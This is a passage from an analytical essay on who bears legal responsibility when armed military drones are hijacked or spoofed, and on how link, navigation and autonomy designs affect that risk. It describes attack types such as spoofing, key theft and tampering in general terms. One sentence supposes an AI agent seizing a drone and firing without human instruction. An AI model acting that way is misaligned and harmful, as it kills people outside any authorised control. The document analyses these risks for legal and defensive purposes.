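The argument for including security in the review starts from Article 51 of the same protocol, which reviewers already have to apply. It prohibits the use of weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and whether an operator can direct a drone depends partly on whether an enemy can divert it. Enemy interference is also part of a combat drone's normal use, because the other side can be expected to attack its radio links, so a reviewer who considers how the drone performs in fog should also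 consider how it performs under spoofing.

That argument is the stronger one, but it supports only a modest conclusion. A flaw that a major intelligence service could exploit after months of work doesn't make a drone impossible to aim, any more than an occasional engine failure does. Only a drone so open to takeover that its owner could not expect to keep control of it would be unlawful in itself. For other drones, a review can sensibly set conditions, such as not carrying missiles on routine patrols near an opponent known for electronic warfare. A state that knew of a takeover flaw and left it out of the review would have reviewed the drone badly, even if the drone was lawful.

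Timing is a further difficulty, because engineers often find flaws after a weapon has entered service. *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposes that states review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets, or its anticipated effects. The draft does not cover the discovery of a flaw, which leaves the weapon unchanged but may change what everyone should anticipate. Repairing the flaw does modify the weapon, so making it safer could trigger a review that discovering the flaw did not.

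Reviewers may also lack the means to judge. In 2017 Vignard wrote that no one could verify that a system based on an artificial neural network would perform as requested, because its reasoning was too convoluted to trace back from the output. Systems that keep learning after deployment are even harder to verify, since the weapon in service differs somewhat from the one reviewed. Vignard was writing mainly about performance, but a reviewer who cannot explain a strange result also cannot tell whether tampering caused it.

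### Whether a known flaw breaches the duty of precaution

Article 57 applies to the people who plan and carry out operations, so it remains relevant on the day of the flight. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The article also contains the broader duty of constant care that CCDCOE applied to defenders who hack missiles.

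A drone is a means of attack, and choosing one with a known flaw is a choice of means. A commander who could send either a repaired drone or an unrepaired one on the same strike, and sends the unrepaired one, has passed up an easy precaution. The argument is less direct for the hypothetical strike, because the launching state planned only to watch a road, and the detailed duties about attacks arguably did not apply yet. The duty of constant care did apply, and taking the missile off the aircraft would have hindered the mission very little.

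Lawyers, however, have traditionally understood precautions as limits on an armed force's own fire, such as checking the target, choosing a smaller bomb or attacking a factory at night when it is empty. On that view, "incidental" harm is harm from the force's own attack, and the people in the building died in somebody else's attack. It may also seem perverse that an enemy could put the launching state in breach of the law by committing a crime with that state's drone. Armies have always lost rifles to people who went on to murder civilians with them, and few lawyers would call each loss a breach of Article 57.

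A more practical objection is that withdrawing every vulnerable drone could leave soldiers without the aircraft that warn them of an ambush, and could leave other civilians less protected if a less accurate weapon replaces the drone. A legal duty that began only when a state knew of a flaw might also encourage armed forces not to look for flaws. That risk is a reason to extend the duty to flaws a state should have known about, rather than to excuse the ones it knew about.

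Whether a state is at fault for losing control of a drone depends heavily on what counts as knowing that the drone was vulnerable. Vignard recounts that in 2014 the head of the Pentagon's test office concluded that nearly all the weapon systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. If such general knowledge were enough to put a state at fault, the United States would have had to stop using most of its arsenal. The age of a flaw doesn't prove neglect either, because a state cannot repair a flaw nobody has found. Vignard quotes an estimate that software flaws took ten months on average to be discovered and repaired, and the Heartbleed bug was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

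A state sometimes finds a software flaw and keeps it secret. Vignard mentions EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting such a flaw that a government agency had developed and stored. Hackers stole and leaked it, and in 2017 it became part of the WannaCry ransomware. An intelligence agency might likewise keep quiet about a flaw in a radio component because the enemy's drones use it, even though its own air force's drones use it too. The commander who launches one of those drones would not know about the flaw, but the agency and the air force are organs of the same state, so the state could hardly plead ignorance after a hijacking.

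Article 57 is probably best read to mean that a state breaches its duty when it knew of the specific flaw, could have repaired or worked around it in time, and could have carried out the mission without taking the risk. CCDCOE raised a similar possibility about the state whose missile was open to hackers but did not develop the idea, and no court appears to have applied Article 57 in this way. A government could therefore argue that it owed its enemy's civilians no duty to secure its own equipment.

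### Why force majeure usually fails

A launching state might admit that it had an obligation and argue that the hijack made compliance impossible. Under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, force majeure excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to perform an obligation. The excuse is most useful when an intruder flies the drone into a third country, since a state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to. Both weather and human interference can qualify. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a state that loses part of its territory to an insurrection.

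After American military aircraft entered Yugoslav airspace in 1946, the acting secretary of state, William Clayton, promised that they would not cross Yugoslavia without permission unless forced to by circumstances beyond their control, such as bad weather, loss of direction or mechanical trouble. A spoofed drone has lost its direction in much the same way. But Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) points out that the excuse does not cover situations that result from the state's own "neglect or default", even if the injury was an accident. The article concerns Russian aircraft and drones that had not been hijacked, but the same rule applies to any state.

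A state that left a known security flaw unrepaired can hardly call the hijack unforeseen, and it can't call it irresistible if an available repair would have stopped it. Under Article 23, a state that has assumed the risk also can't claim force majeure. An official who signs a decision to keep flying unrepaired drones until the next overhaul comes close to assuming that risk on the state's behalf.

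Neglect means more than an imperfect effort. According to the commentary, a state may still invoke force majeure if it contributed unwittingly, by doing something in good faith that it might have done differently in hindsight. An air force whose engineers tested the link properly and missed a flaw would have a decent case. Even then, the articles leave open whether it should compensate a neighbour for material loss. Ukraine made a similar point in non-legal terms when it apologised to the Baltic states and blamed Russian interference. The allies who asked Kyiv for tighter control were in effect asking about neglect.

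### When the intruder's act breaks the chain of blame

Most people blame a deliberate killing on the killer. In the classic legal account of this intuition, *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal connection between an earlier person's carelessness and the harm. The hacker in the hypothetical strike studied the building and fired of their own accord, so the strike was such an act.

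The intuition weakens when the duty existed to guard against such a person. A sentry who leaves the armoury unlocked can't excuse himself by saying that the thief chose freely to steal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* takes the same position. If the likelihood of someone else's act is what makes a person's conduct negligent, that act does not free them from liability, even if it is a crime. Authentication on a weapon's data link exists mainly to keep hostile people out, so leaving it out makes a hostile takeover likely.

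English judges have been stricter. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island training camp after their supervising officers had gone to bed, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords decided that the Home Office could owe the owners a duty of care. But Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought that a later person's wrongdoing should count against the careless party only if it was very likely, not merely foreseeable. The escape met that test because boys trying to leave an island will very probably take a boat. An air force could argue that a killing with a hijacked drone does not, since nobody has publicly confirmed one.

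Lord Reid's test suits yachts better than missiles, because the care a risk deserves depends on how bad the result would be as well as how probable it is. A small chance that a stranger fires a missile at a house justifies more precaution than a large chance of a scratched hull. For drones, the reasonable rule is that the launching side is still to blame after a hijacking if its people knew, or should have known, of a practical way in and could have closed it with reasonable effort and expense. They are to blame for carelessness with a weapon, while only the hacker is to blame for murder.

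To get compensation, a claimant also has to show that better security would have prevented the strike. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but it refused to order financial compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have prevented the genocide. A launching state could similarly argue that a determined intruder would have found another way in.

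### The operator, the commander, the official and the manufacturer

The state's responsibility does not settle which people are to blame. The authorised operator is the most visible person involved and often the least at fault. Once the controls stop working, the operator can report the loss, follow the lost-link procedure and try any remaining channels. An operator who fires on a falsified picture has some protection in criminal law, because war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally require intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact can remove both. An operator who saw that the camera and the map disagreed and fired anyway would have a much weaker defence.

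Command responsibility covers only the crimes of subordinates, so it doesn't extend to the hacker's strike. It also doesn't cover subordinates who postponed a software repair, because that is not a war crime. The remaining liability is mostly under national law, where a commander might be charged with neglect of duty or negligent killing. On the day of the flight, commanders are the only people in the chain who can keep the drone on the ground or send it up unarmed.

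Officials who buy weapons make their decisions much earlier. A concept note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which UNODA (2026) published with the programme of the Geneva talks, calls procurement a "consequential phase" because states then specify how people will work with the machine and conduct their legal reviews. If the contract leaves out cyber security, as GAO found in some American contracts, the omission carries over into later stages. The official who drafted the contract will probably never face trial, because committees share such decisions and years may pass before anyone is hurt. But officials act for the state, so the omission is legally attributable to it.

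Manufacturers know the most about the machine, but not always everything. Vignard warned that armed forces increasingly adapt civilian components whose designers did not consider military security, and that suppliers may introduce weaknesses by accident or on purpose. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a US military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. A company would therefore keep this protection if it built an insecure link exactly as ordered and disclosed the risk, but lose it if it hid the flaw.

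Victims may be unable to win damages even from a careless manufacturer. After an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims in 1992 because the claims arose from combat. Families who sued over a hijacked American drone could expect a similar objection, though they could reply that American forces did not carry out the attack.

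### An unrepaired drone and an unknown intruder

A more detailed version of the hypothetical strike shows how these rules combine. In January, an air force's engineers discover that an outsider could send flight and weapon commands to one type of drone. In March, the manufacturer delivers a fix that would ground each drone for two days. A procurement official postpones the work until the annual overhaul in September because the squadron is short of aircraft. In April, the commander receives a notice that the control link "may be vulnerable to a capable opponent" but changes nothing.

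In July the commander sends an unrepaired, armed drone to watch a road. An intruder takes it over and fires its missile into a building, killing five civilians. The operator reports the loss of control within a minute. Investigators confirm from the drone's records that the intruder used the January flaw, but they never identify the intruder.

| Party | What they knew and did | Likely responsibility |
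|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Chose the building and fired | Fully responsible for the killings, but nobody can put them on trial |
| Operator | Lost the controls and reported it at once | None |
| Commander | Had a vague warning and sent an armed drone on a mission that needed only a camera | Some blame; perhaps military discipline |
| Procurement official | Knew of the flaw and the repair, and postponed the repair for six months | Serious blame, but a trial is unlikely |
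| Manufacturer | Sold a flawed drone and delivered a repair within two months | Little, unless it had hidden the flaw earlier |
| Launching state | Answers for the commander and the official | Probably breached its duty of constant care; owes reparation if the breach caused the deaths |

The official is a better candidate for blame than the commander, although the commander gave the order to fly. The official had exact information and could weigh two days in a hangar against the danger, while the commander had only one cautiously worded sentence. If the notice had included a plain warning that an intruder could fire the missile, most of the blame for the launch would move to the commander, so an air force that words its warnings vaguely is partly choosing who will be at fault later.

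The launching state's responsibility is easier to establish here than usual, because the records connect the deaths to a flaw that the March repair would have closed. If the intruder had instead used a password bought from a crew member, the postponed repair would have had nothing to do with the deaths. The official would have taken the same risk with the same people's lives, but the victims would have no claim based on that risk, though they might have one based on the crew member's sale of the password. Moral philosophers call this kind of difference moral luck, and the law of compensation mostly accepts it.

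If the engineers had found the flaw the day before the flight, the state would probably have breached no obligation, unless it should have found the flaw sooner. If the building stood in a neighbouring country at peace, that country could complain that the drone had violated its sovereignty, and the launching state would have to rely on force majeure as its defence. That defence would fail here because the state postponed the repair.

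### Whether a hijack creates a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 to describe a problem with learning machines. Manufacturers and operators ordinarily answer for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could predict, and Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame them for that behavior. Societies would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

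Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a robot that chooses its own targets commits an atrocity. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and part of being autonomous is being able to make choices they did not foresee. Its commander did not decide whom it would attack. Blaming the robot is pointless because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

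The five deaths in the example do not fit this pattern. The intruder knew what the drone would do, controlled it and can suffer punishment, so all the conditions that Matthias and Sparrow found missing are present, and only the intruder's name is unknown. The families are in the same dreadful position as relatives after an unsolved murder, but a confession or new evidence could identify the person responsible, whereas no evidence could fill the gap that Sparrow described.

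The intruder is fully responsible for the five killings, and the commander and the official on the launching side answer for a different and smaller wrong. Each of them is to blame for only a little, and neither share seems to match five deaths, but this doesn't leave a gap in responsibility because the two of them don't have to account for the whole wrong.

Other kinds of interference come closer to a true responsibility gap. If an AI agent takes over the drone and fires without instructions from any human, Sparrow's argument applies fully to the agent. A diverted drone that explodes at random is an intermediate case, because the spoofer can be reckless without having chosen to kill anyone. Tampering with a weapon that selects its own targets is perhaps the worst case, because investigators might not be able to tell whether a bad target selection came from the weapon's own system or from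 the intruder.

The launching state can also exploit the difficulty of finding the culprit. If an air force operator bombs the wrong house, the air force can claim that somebody hacked the drone, and it holds the records that would disprove the claim. In the Corfu Channel case, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence and inference because Albania had exclusive control of its waters. The same approach would let a court draw conclusions from missing flight records, which would give states a reason to keep good ones.

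Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the crucial question, even for autonomous weapons, is whether a technology distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. Their argument suggests a complaint that holds even if no one is caught. Postponing the repair gave the air force two more days' use of each aircraft, while people living near the road bore the risk without any say in it.

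### Control and security in the official texts

Governments have written about hacked weapons mostly as a security issue. When they write about losing control, they usually mean a machine acting by itself. The UN expert group's 2018 report refers to "breakaway from human control", which suggests a weapon escaping its operators rather than an outsider stealing it. The same session produced the wording on cyber security that later became guiding principle (f).

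Principle (f), from 2019, names hacking and data spoofing and is the clearest reference to hijacking in the group's work. But it provides only that states "should" consider the safeguards, and only when they develop or acquire a weapon. The official in the example acquired the drone years before anyone knew of the flaw, so the principle would have given no guidance on whether to postpone the repair. Under the neighbouring principles on responsibility, states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control. An intruder is outside that chain, but the principles do not state this.

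The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 came closest to treating a hijack as a loss of control in its 2012 version, which used that phrase about unauthorised parties. But both that version and the 2023 one, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026, address the problem through engineering. Designers must include safety features, protection against tampering and cyber security suited to the potential consequences of interference. The 2023 version also requires tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander and operators intended must break it off or seek further input from an operator.

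Matching security to consequences is a useful standard because it would require stronger security for a drone carrying a missile than for the same drone carrying a camera. The directive is internal policy, so breaking it is not in itself a breach of international law. But the directive could still be evidence of what the Pentagon considered practicable, which would make it harder for the American government to argue that securing a drone had not been feasible.

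The expert group's December 2025 draft doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cyber security, although much of it concerns control. One clause would require states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters "without human intervention". A hijack would satisfy that clause, because a hacker who rewrites the parameters is a human intervening. Another clause would exclude the hacker, because it requires that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects. The group also proposed that states have effective procedures for investigating incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, which would at least oblige the air force in the example to look for the cause.

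The group's final text of September 2026 has less detail in the places where security might have fitted. When the chair introduced it to other delegations, he listed a definition of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and accountability. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, did not mention hacking. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the negotiators removed references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

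The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to keep these provisions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the requirements to test in realistic and variable conditions essential to making human control meaningful. Traceability would have mattered especially after a hijack, since it would help investigators establish whether a strike came from the operator, the software or a hijacker. The chair had already dropped a paragraph from the draft of 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might dilute existing obligations. Austria's delegate said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Armenia regretted that the draft did not address the risk of autonomous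 weapons falling into the wrong hands.

Even a stronger text might not have covered the hypothetical strike. The text covers only autonomous weapons, and News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that not all military drones qualify. But according to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last evening of the talks that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone with an automatic attack mode might therefore fall under the text even if a hijacker steers it by hand and never uses that mode.

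### Two sets of negotiations

These texts rarely address control and security together, partly because different diplomats negotiate them. Vignard found almost no contact between the UN's weapons experts and its cyber experts, and noted that different sections of foreign ministries usually followed the two sets of talks. The cyber groups had between 15 and 25 member states and met in private, without observers. The weapons talks were open to the convention's members, campaigners and invited experts. Human control and the review of new weapons were central to the weapons talks but absent from the cyber talks.

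The separation could have been avoided. When states set up the weapons group in late 2016, they noted that it should further consider "risks posed by cyber operations" in relation to autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft still had no provision on them.

The cyber talks have since become permanent. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes a single Global Mechanism under the UN General Assembly, which was due to begin work by March 2026. It replaces a series of temporary groups and reports to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In October 2026 that committee also approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so both subjects now come before it. But a permanent cyber body with its own agenda may entrench the division between them. Vignard's advice against a merger still holds, but each set of talks could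 take account of the other.

In November 2026 the Review Conference gave the weapons experts two more years, which leaves time for that. Their mandate also lets them recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three could block a binding protocol.

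States might agree on a hijacking provision more easily than on most of the disputed issues, because no government gains from having strangers fire its weapons. The experts could write one without a new theory of human control. In a clause like the one on mission parameters in the December draft, they could replace "human intervention" with intervention by an authorised human, and add that states should repair known ways for anyone else to intervene. The United States might still object, since Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that it sought flexibility even in a non-binding text. Some governments may also not want to promise to repair flaws that their intelligence agencies would like to keep.

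## Securing drones: links, onboard autonomy and the means to intervene

The surest way to stop a stranger from commanding a drone in flight is to build it without a data link, since a link gives an intruder a possible way in. But without one, the authorised operator can't correct the weapon's errors or call off the strike, even if a school bus stops beside the target.

Armies in Ukraine cut the link to their drones mainly because of jamming. Armies rarely do so for fear of hijackers, but the designs they adopt against jamming also change what an intruder can achieve.

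### Encrypted and authenticated links

Encryption scrambles the traffic on a link so that outsiders can't read it, and authentication checks who sent it. A link can have either without the other. Encryption would have kept the militants in Iraq from watching the Predators' video, but stopping an intruder from steering a drone or firing its weapons takes authentication.

Authentication is the main defence against hostile use, but it does almost nothing against jamming and doesn't protect the separate satellite signals the drone uses to find its position.

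Managing the secret keys is harder than the mathematics behind them. If every drone of a type shares one key, an enemy who recovers it from a single wreck may be able to command the others. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one aircraft, but someone has to load and track every key. Ukraine produced around two million drones in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which draws on interviews by the Washington research institute CSIS.

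Many of these drones cost only a few hundred dollars, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes. An officer might reasonably spend little on securing a cheap quadcopter that carries a grenade for fifteen minutes, but spending so little would be reckless for an aircraft that carries missiles over a town all day.

### Fibre-optic cable and longer links

Some pilots in Ukraine steer their drones through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it. Because the fibre carries commands and pictures as light, radio jamming has no effect on the link. An intruder would need physical access to the cable, the drone or the pilot's equipment, which makes a takeover in flight very unlikely. The pilot also steers by the camera picture, so a false satellite position has little effect.

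A fibre-optic cable comes closest to avoiding the trade-off, because it keeps a human in control without a radio link for hackers to attack. But its range is usually some tens of kilometres at most, far too short to reach the Russian ports that Ukraine's long-range drones attack. The drone must also carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag and break.

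Ukraine has also moved towards longer control links. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until the summer of 2026, announced that pilots could control interceptor drones (small drones that destroy other drones) from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. According to UNN's *Ukraine is the first to systematically implement long-range remote control*, he said pilots could work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad.

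Remote piloting is partly meant to protect the pilots. Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025), and Fedorov wanted operators to work from any city in Ukraine until autonomy could replace them. Remote piloting keeps a human deciding on each target, but it sends commands through more networks and machines that have to be secured. The risk of hijacking is easier to accept with interceptors than with strike drones, because an interceptor carries a small charge meant for another drone.

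### Finding the way without satellites

A drone can also navigate using images of the ground. It compares images from its camera or radar with stored images of the terrain, or estimates its movement from one image to the next. *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, lists both methods among the ways drones operate without satellite signals.

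Navigating by matching camera images to stored ones is the most direct protection against diversion by spoofing, because the false signal no longer determines the drone's route. It does not reduce human control, since the operator can still make every decision about targets. However, the matching may fail over snow-covered fields, open water or land changed by shelling, and an intruder could falsify the stored images before launch.

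Better navigation would do more than better authentication to prevent incidents like those in the Baltic, because the main suspicion is interference with the drones' positioning, not forged commands.

### Letting software finish an attack that a human began

Many Ukrainian drones now carry software that takes over near the target. According to Wilson and Donnelly, the pilot flies to the area and draws a box around a target on the screen, and the software then flies the drone into whatever is in the box, without satellite positioning or a video link.

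According to The Decoder, CSIS found that software of this kind raised the hit rate of small drones whose pilots steer by camera from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones are then often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine. One such module costs between 50 and 100 dollars. CSIS based its figures on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Even half that improvement, though, would explain why armies want the software.

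In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its communications link. A person had selected the tank, and the drone guided itself through the last phase of the attack. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers make a similar claim for their Tyuvik drones, which they say need neither satellite navigation nor contact with the pilot to strike a target that an operator has picked.

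These attacks resemble van Diggelen and colleagues' guided torpedo, which carries out a decision that people made earlier. The important difference from a fully autonomous drone is how long the weapon flies without anyone being able to intervene. McAuliffe mentions one package that guides a drone through the final 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A family could walk into view in that time, but much less can change than during a flight of several hours. If the drone really does ignore all commands once it has locked on to its target, an intruder can't redirect it during those 18 seconds either.

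Some interceptors similarly divide the work between software and an operator. Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* reports Fedorov's claim that the system automates 95 per cent of an interception, but an operator still follows the enemy drones and selects the target.

### Drones that chose targets with nobody watching

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Ukrainian officials and drone experts said it was then supposed to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching them.

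The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation. The drones had cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. So nobody could have hijacked them by radio or stopped them when people started running.

"Guided entirely by AI" slightly overstates the autonomy of the drone that killed three people, because people had sent it to a particular gas station. McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy. The distinction matters for blame because a person had already chosen a civilian site. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story. Kramer's newspaper saw the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed what they were. However, Meduza noted that the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage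 of the drone that killed the three people.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding on the final attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and Kokhanovskyy has a professional interest in the technology. McAuliffe, apparently writing about the same test, noted reports that the drones were pre-programmed, which would make it doubtful that they selected targets independently.

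Russia's V2U drone raises a similar doubt. Ukrainian analysts found that versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, according to McAuliffe. That means nobody was steering them, but it doesn't prove that their software chose the targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either. The evidence that software chose the target is stronger in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators also examined the code and said it showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to attack. In the report that The Decoder described in April 2026, CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. The disagreement is probably partly about what "fully" means and partly about how much investigators can prove from a wreck.

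Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

### Klincewicz and the closed gateway

Klincewicz thought this was the wrong direction because he expected the software for ethical autonomy to be too complex to secure. He cited research that found a strong correlation between a program's complexity and its number of faults, and concluded that the only viable way to limit the risk was never to deploy autonomous weapons.

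Klincewicz also considered the objection that a weapon that accepts no messages should be safe even with faulty software, because an intruder can exploit a bug only through a "communication gateway". He accepted that such a weapon would be difficult or impossible to hijack, but he thought the drawbacks were too great. Like an artillery shell, it could not be recalled once fired, so it would suit only stable and predictable places such as a desert or the open sea. It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible if it killed innocent people after everyone had acted in good faith.

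The drones over Zaporizhzhia had no such gateway, and Russia used them in a city. Klincewicz wrote about where a sealed weapon would be useful, and he underestimated how readily an army would use one elsewhere. In a note, he wondered whether an autonomous weapon would need satellite positioning, which would leave one signal open to interference. Navigating by images of the terrain seems to have solved that problem cheaply.

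His argument about complexity applies to these weapons less well than he expected, because their software does not include the ethical reasoning that was supposed to make it so complicated. A drone trained to recognise propane tanks does not take account of people standing next to them. It resembles the robot in Dennett's story that pulls out the wagon with the bomb still on it. Simple software may be harder to hack, but it is less able to tell when an attack would be wrong.

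Complexity in one part of a drone need not expose the rest. The HACMS researchers kept the code that accepted commands in a small verified compartment, so the camera's software could be untidy without exposing that code to attack.

Even without a link, an intruder could still tamper with the maps, target descriptions and software that people load before launch. Wilson and Donnelly imagine a state secretly altering the targeting settings of an enemy's drone swarm so that it attacks civilian infrastructure, with no operator watching who could notice that something was wrong. They also describe markings that can make recognition software mistake a tank for something harmless, which would let an opponent influence the attack without sending the drone any command.

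### When the live link is safer

Klincewicz admitted in a note that his conclusion depended on a quantitative comparison of risks that he had not made. A simple version compares two armed drones that have the same target-selecting software but differ in whether they have a live link through which an operator can stop an attack.

Let *h* be the chance per flight that an intruder uses the link to carry out a hostile strike. Let *w* be the chance that the software picks a wrong target, and *s* the share of those errors that an operator would stop. Without a link, the chance of a wrongful strike is *w*. With one, it is *h* + *w*(1 − *s*), which is the hijackings plus the errors the operator misses. The link is therefore safer when

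*h* < *w* × *s*.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how to compare a drone that has a link to its operator with one that has none. Suppose the software picks a wrong target on 2 per cent of flights, the operator would stop 60 per cent of those errors, and an intruder uses the link to carry out a wrongful strike on 0.1 per cent of flights. In 10,000 flights, the software makes 200 errors. With the link, the operator stops 120 of them and intruders add 10 strikes, so there are 90 wrongful strikes, compared with 200 without the link.

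Changing any one of the three numbers can reverse the answer.

| Invented case, per 10,000 flights | Software errors | Errors the operator stops | Hostile strikes through the link | Wrongful strikes with a link | Wrongful strikes without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 120 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| Poorly secured link | 200 | 120 | 150 | 230 | 200 |
| Overloaded operator, who stops 4 per cent of errors | 200 | 8 | 10 | 202 | 200 |
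| Much better software, wrong on 0.1 per cent of flights | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

With the starting software and operator, the link stops being worth having at about 120 hostile strikes (exactly 121, because a hijacked flight can't also suffer an ordinary software error). Even a link that looks well secured may not be worth having if one person supervises twenty drones and approves everything. As target recognition improves, the operator has fewer errors to catch, so the link has to be more secure to be worth having.

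The inequality gives every wrongful strike the same weight. Klincewicz assumed that a hijacked weapon would do much more harm than a soldier who breaks the rules, and an intruder can choose the most crowded building in sight. The answer changes when a hostile strike is given the weight of 12 ordinary errors. At a weight of 15, the 10 hostile strikes in the starting case count as much as 150 ordinary errors, and the drone without a link is safer.

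It also assumes that the operator wants to stop wrongful strikes. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones in Zaporizhzhia at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. An operator with orders to hit the gas station would probably have let the drone continue, so *s* would have been close to zero in that attack.

Average rates can also mislead because drones of one type share their flaws, so *h* could be zero for five years and then very large for one afternoon. Software errors can cluster too, if every drone misreads the same kind of roof. A careful planner would want to know the worst rate over a short period as well as the average.

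Nobody has published the real values. No killing with a hijacked drone has been confirmed, which suggests that *h* has been small so far. That favours keeping the link, but the comparison leaves out whether the drone reaches its target, which seems to matter most to armies. A commander whose hit rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent without the link will be hard to persuade to keep it with arguments about *h*.

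### What each design does to the five outcomes

| Design | Denial | Diversion | Capture | Hostile use | Hidden tampering | Can the operator stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, authenticated radio link | Jamming still works | False satellite signals still work | Harder for an intruder to fly it down | Very hard without the key | Harder through the link, still possible before launch | Yes, while the link lasts |
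| Fibre-optic cable | Jamming fails, but the cable can break | Unlikely, since the pilot steers by camera | Possible after a crash | Needs physical access | Still possible before launch | Yes, until the cable breaks |
| Navigation without satellites | The data link can still fail | Much harder | Harder to lure it to a false landing place | Little change | Stored maps become a target | No change |
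| Human picks the target, software finishes | Jamming near the target fails | Unlikely in the final approach | Little change | Shut out after the drone locks on | Tracking software becomes a target | Not in the final seconds |
| Software picks the target, no link | No data link to jam | Possible, and it may attack what it finds there, as perhaps at Rēzekne | Possible if it fails to explode | No link to seize | The main way in | No |

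Most of these measures can be combined. A drone with an authenticated link, navigation by terrain and a short automatic final approach would resist four of the outcomes fairly well and let a human intervene during nearly all of the flight. The exception is hidden tampering, which only care in the factory, the workshop and the ground station can prevent.

### What the drone does when the link fails

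The usual fail-safe options for a drone that loses contact are to return, to land or to destroy itself.

Returning home preserves the aircraft and harms nobody if it works, but the drone needs to know where home is. Iran in effect claims to have exploited this fail-safe to capture the RQ-170. Whether or not that is true, a return function that relies on satellite signals is only as trustworthy as those signals.

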